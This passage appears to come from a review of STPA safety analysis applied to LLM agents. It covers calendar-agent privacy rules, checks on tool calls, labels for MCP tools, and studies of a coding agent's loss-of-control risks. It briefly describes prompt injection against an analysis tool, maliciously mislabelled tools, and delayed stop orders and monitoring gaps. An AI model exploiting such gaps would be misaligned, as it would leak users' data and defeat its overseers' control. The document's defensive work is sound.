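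- An email about an event may include only its essential details, which are the time, location, title and description. It must leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorizes it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else who is attending.

A language model might follow these requirements most of the time, but ordinary software can't check them, because someone has to judge what counts as "private" or "prompt". The researchers therefore turn each one into a formal specification. The first specification makes the details of every event private from anyone not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must leave out anything private from its recipient. The user can confirm the privacy labels. The second specification requires the agent to follow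 each change directly with one email to every attendee.

The first specification is a case of information-flow control, like the rules in Fides, and the second limits the order of actions. The agent needs both, because blocking all email would prevent leaks but leave colleagues waiting in an empty room.

The privacy rule treats the appointment's title as private from the colleagues because they are not attending, so no model has to recognize that the appointment is sensitive. Doshi et al. contrast this with using a second model to screen outgoing email, which could miss a sensitive title or block a harmless one.

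But the agent moved the meeting because of the appointment, so on a strict reading of the rule about derived information, even the new time derives from private information. The paper suggests that the agent could remove unrelated events from its context before writing the email, or that the user could approve the disclosure.

The published example also leaves out much of a full STPA. It has no control structure diagram, does not go through the four ways a command can be unsafe, and gives no set of loss scenarios. It usefully shows how to get from a loss to a rule that software can enforce, but it is weak evidence about how well the whole method works on agents.

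### Four kinds of rule

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for enforcing these specifications into four kinds. A program separate from the agent would check each tool call before it ran.

| Kind of rule | What the program does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Makes sure the action happens | After each change, one email goes to each attendee |
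| Allow | Lets the action through without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Whether to include private information in an email |

Developers can choose how strict to be. A strict program could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. That would prevent the leak, but the agent usually has to list events to find a conflict, so it could then no longer send the notices that the second specification requires. A developer who accepts more risk could allow emails that use an approved template or pass a keyword filter. The program could also ask the user only about emails that go outside the company.

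The researchers want the program to ask only when a decision could lead to a real loss, because people stop paying attention when they get too many requests, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also suggested.

### Labels from the server

The program can enforce such rules only if it knows which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP, whose annotations are optional, should require servers to provide at least three labels:

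- what the tool can do, such as read, write or run programs
- whether the data is confidential
- whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

With these labels, the program could stop data marked private from reaching any tool marked as able to write to an outside service. If a server couldn't tell whether a field held personal information, it could label the field "unsure", and the program could ask the user.

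The SAMOS system described earlier also labels tools, but the tool's developer or the deployer writes the labels by hand. If labels were part of the protocol, the server's developer would do more of that work, and they know better than most deployers what each field contains.

### What the Alloy check showed

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for writing logical models of software. Their model includes the tools, the messages between them, and labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorized to have it. Alloy's analyzer then searched every possible sequence of steps, up to a limited length, for a leak.

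Without the rules, the analyzer quickly found sequences that broke the specifications, including one that leaked private data in an email to an outsider. It found none with the rules on, and safe sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without leaking private data.

The analyzer considered every call the model could make within the limit, whereas ordinary testing covers only the calls the model happens to make. The result of this check therefore does not depend on how well the language model behaves.

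The analysis depends on the length limit, the tools in the model and accurate labels. A leak that needed a sequence longer than the limit could be missed, and the paper does not give the limit. Some safe sequences remained, which shows that the agent could still do its job, but not how often it would. The benchmark tests of Fides did measure how often.

Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. They planned to build it, to find easier ways for developers to write labels, and to try the process on a wider range of real tools. They also planned to measure how many risky interactions the process covers, how often it interrupts users, and how much it reduces usefulness.

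### Trails, groups of agents and a coding assistant

Two of these researchers had earlier applied STPA to a simpler product. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to suggest ideas at each step. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated one hazard, that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

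The existing assistant had few safeguards to analyze, so the researchers designed some for three of the hazards and then looked for flaws in their design. They had planned a dashboard for an operator to monitor the assistant. In the later steps of STPA, they found that nothing in the plan ensured that the operator would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep checking after receiving too many alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator each month.

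That is a good example of what the later steps can add, but the list of fifty hazards is less convincing. It is far longer than the handbook's seven to ten, and one entry, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues themselves found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable once they included less severe losses.

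Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) started instead from known types of failure. Their guidance, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, is for organizations that run several agents together, such as a personnel agent that works with agents for computer accounts and payroll. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and describe six ways such a group can fail. For example, agents built on similar models may all make the same mistake, or agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them.

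Reid and colleagues recommend looking for these failures in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. This connects the analysis to testing more directly than STPA does. But an analyst who works from their list of six failures may miss others. Reid and colleagues also assume that one organization controls all the agents, and they leave out attackers and the severity of the harm. Someone who connects an assistant to a stranger's server would therefore need a wider analysis.

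Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to one case, an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. The methods produced different kinds of findings:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a written plan. It turned up about 50, including duties that the published documents assign to nobody.
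- STPA looks for unsafe commands. One was an order to stop the agent that comes too late because the warning arrives late or the approval process is slow.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variation adds up to a problem. One was a new model that arrives overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.

FRAM suits the gradual changes that pre-release tests miss, such as users giving an agent more and more permissions. But analysts using it are supposed to observe how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology behaves much the same way each time, which is not true of a language model. They applied STECA and STPA in their standard form.

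They discarded two of their FRAM findings, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it concerned ordinary software quality management. They did not confirm that any of the remaining hazards occur in practice, and they did not rank them because they had no data on frequency or harm. Their results are therefore a list of possible hazards for a company to check against its own systems.

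### Language models as assistants to the analyst

STPA is slow and repetitive, and language models can do some of the work. GPT-4o took a few minutes and less than $2 to suggest hazards for all 145 losses in the trail study. A developer with no training in safety engineering could afford that, but might accept the suggestions without much thought. Hong and colleagues warn about over-reliance on the model and superficial analysis. They want developers to judge which hazards matter.

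Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios and a second to group them. They note that this can skew which scenarios the analysts consider and does not guarantee full coverage. A long list can look complete even if the model consistently leaves out one kind of hazard.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analysis tool built on a language model can itself cause harm. It can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or keep no record of how it reached a result. An attacker can also steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system being analysed, which is prompt injection against the safety check.

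The researchers applied STPA to such a tool and used the results to write 29 principles for it. Their software makes a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the slot does not apply, so it can't skip one by accident. But the model can still fill a slot with something trivial, and there are no slots for any controller it left out of the control structure.

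When the tool analyzed its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 found 18 of the 21 principles about how to write an analysis and all 8 about how to run the tool. A weaker pair found 12 of the writing principles and 3 of the running principles. The researchers counted these by searching the output for fixed word patterns, which can show that a topic came up but not whether the analysis of it was sound. They also report that an early result, an apparent jump to full coverage, disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

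In a separate test with 20 adversarial prompts, adding the principles about writing raised the tool's average safety score by 79%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Specific rules therefore seem to improve how such a tool behaves, but the test did not measure whether the tool finds more real hazards.

### Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make the strongest claims for it. They say that in every comparison they know of, it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They report that in some comparisons, which were demanding tests, analysts studied a system that had had an accident they didn't know about, and only those using STPA found the cause. But Leveson and Thomas's handbook omits references and points readers to presentations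 at STPA workshops, so it gives little basis for judging how fair the comparisons were.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Stuttgart that compared STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part could fail and what would follow.

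Twenty-one students were divided into three groups. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students wrote down as many safety requirements for the software as they could find.

| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
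| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took about 23% longer. The handbook describes STPA as much less costly than the older methods, but that was not true for these beginners. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more requirements with more time.

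The figures in the first column add up to 1, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the students wrote down. They don't show how many requirements all three methods missed, or whether the extra ones would have prevented an accident. With only three groups, one unusually good group could have changed the figures a lot.

The same paper describes how Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aerospace industry's recommended process, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the test case. STPA identified hazards that the other process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. This fits the theory, but the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed STPA.

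Evidence from working engineers comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which introduced 59 of its staff to STPA in seminars and workshops. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and no comparison group re-examined the systems with an older method, so any fresh team might have found overlooked flaws.

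The NRC staff were more cautious in the part of the report they wrote. They were concerned about companies relying mainly on STPA or a similar analysis to show that a system is safe. They had no criteria for judging such an analysis or the people who did it, and they did not know how much its quality depended on the analysts' skill.

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA with three other systems methods, including FRAM. Against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the best overall score and identified the largest share of the risks. But a different analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the quality of each method from the skill of its analyst.

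Several studies favor combining methods. An NRC meeting record describes an industry-sponsored comparison of six approaches, including STPA, which found that none was sufficient on its own. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews two studies of autonomous ships that concluded STPA covered the most important hazards. It also reviews a study of mobile robots, which preferred STPA to an older method but recommended using both, and a study of automatic car brakes, which found advantages and disadvantages in every method it tried.

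This is reasonable evidence that STPA finds some hazards that part-by-part methods miss, especially in software, but it does not support the handbook's stronger claim that STPA finds everything the other methods do.

The evidence for AI systems is thinner and consists mostly of examples. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to several AI case studies and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE. Carlucci and colleagues argue that evaluating the model alone would not reveal the hazards on their list, which is plausible because many of them concern delays and duties inside a company. But neither they nor Doshi and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues had a separate team analyze the same system with an older method. Nor did they test whether STPA would find the cause of a past failure by giving an analyst the agent's design without revealing how it had failed.

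### Tools that arrive after the analysis

A control structure is a diagram of a particular system, so it can't be final for an agent that can connect to new tools while it runs. STPA can handle some of this. Leveson and Thomas write that an analyst can start with a single controller, command and controlled process, and can describe actions broadly before adding detail. A rule that refers to labels can also cover tools that were unknown when it was written. For example, a rule that keeps private data away from any tool that can write to an outside service also applies to new tools that can do so.

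The Alloy result holds only for the tools in the model, so anyone who adds a tool to the agent also has to add it to the model and rerun the check. The check is automatic, but a person still has to consider whether the new tool could cause a kind of loss that nobody has listed.

General-purpose agents are harder to analyze because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a specific task for this reason. Carlucci and colleagues did analyze a broader agent, the coding assistant, but their results are also broader. One of their constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. A manager can act on that, but no program could check a single tool call against it. STPA may therefore produce more duties for people than rules for software when the agent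 is broad.

### False labels and missing losses

A server's developer could also supply false labels. If a malicious tool were labeled read-only, a rule about writing to outside services would not stop private data from reaching it. Doshi and colleagues accept that their labels are reliable mainly for tools a company builds itself. For other tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels. They hope software will eventually be able to check some labels against a tool's code.

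Honest developers may also leave labels out or get them wrong. Li and colleagues found that most fields in the public service descriptions they examined had no limit that a program could check. If developers treated privacy labels the same way, many would be missing. The program could ask the user about every unlabeled field, but that would bring back the constant requests that the rules are meant to avoid.

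Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods of this kind, which make an analyst's judgments open to inspection but do not remove them. Thomas reports that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results, but says that people need practice with an expert to become proficient. The full training course takes 80 hours, which a large company could pay for more easily than someone setting up an assistant at home.

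An STPA record links each rule to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so a second analyst can check the reasoning. A loss that the first analyst never listed is harder to notice. If Doshi and colleagues had not listed privacy among the things the user values, they would have had no reason to define a leak in Alloy, and the agent could have passed the check while emailing the appointment to the user's colleagues.
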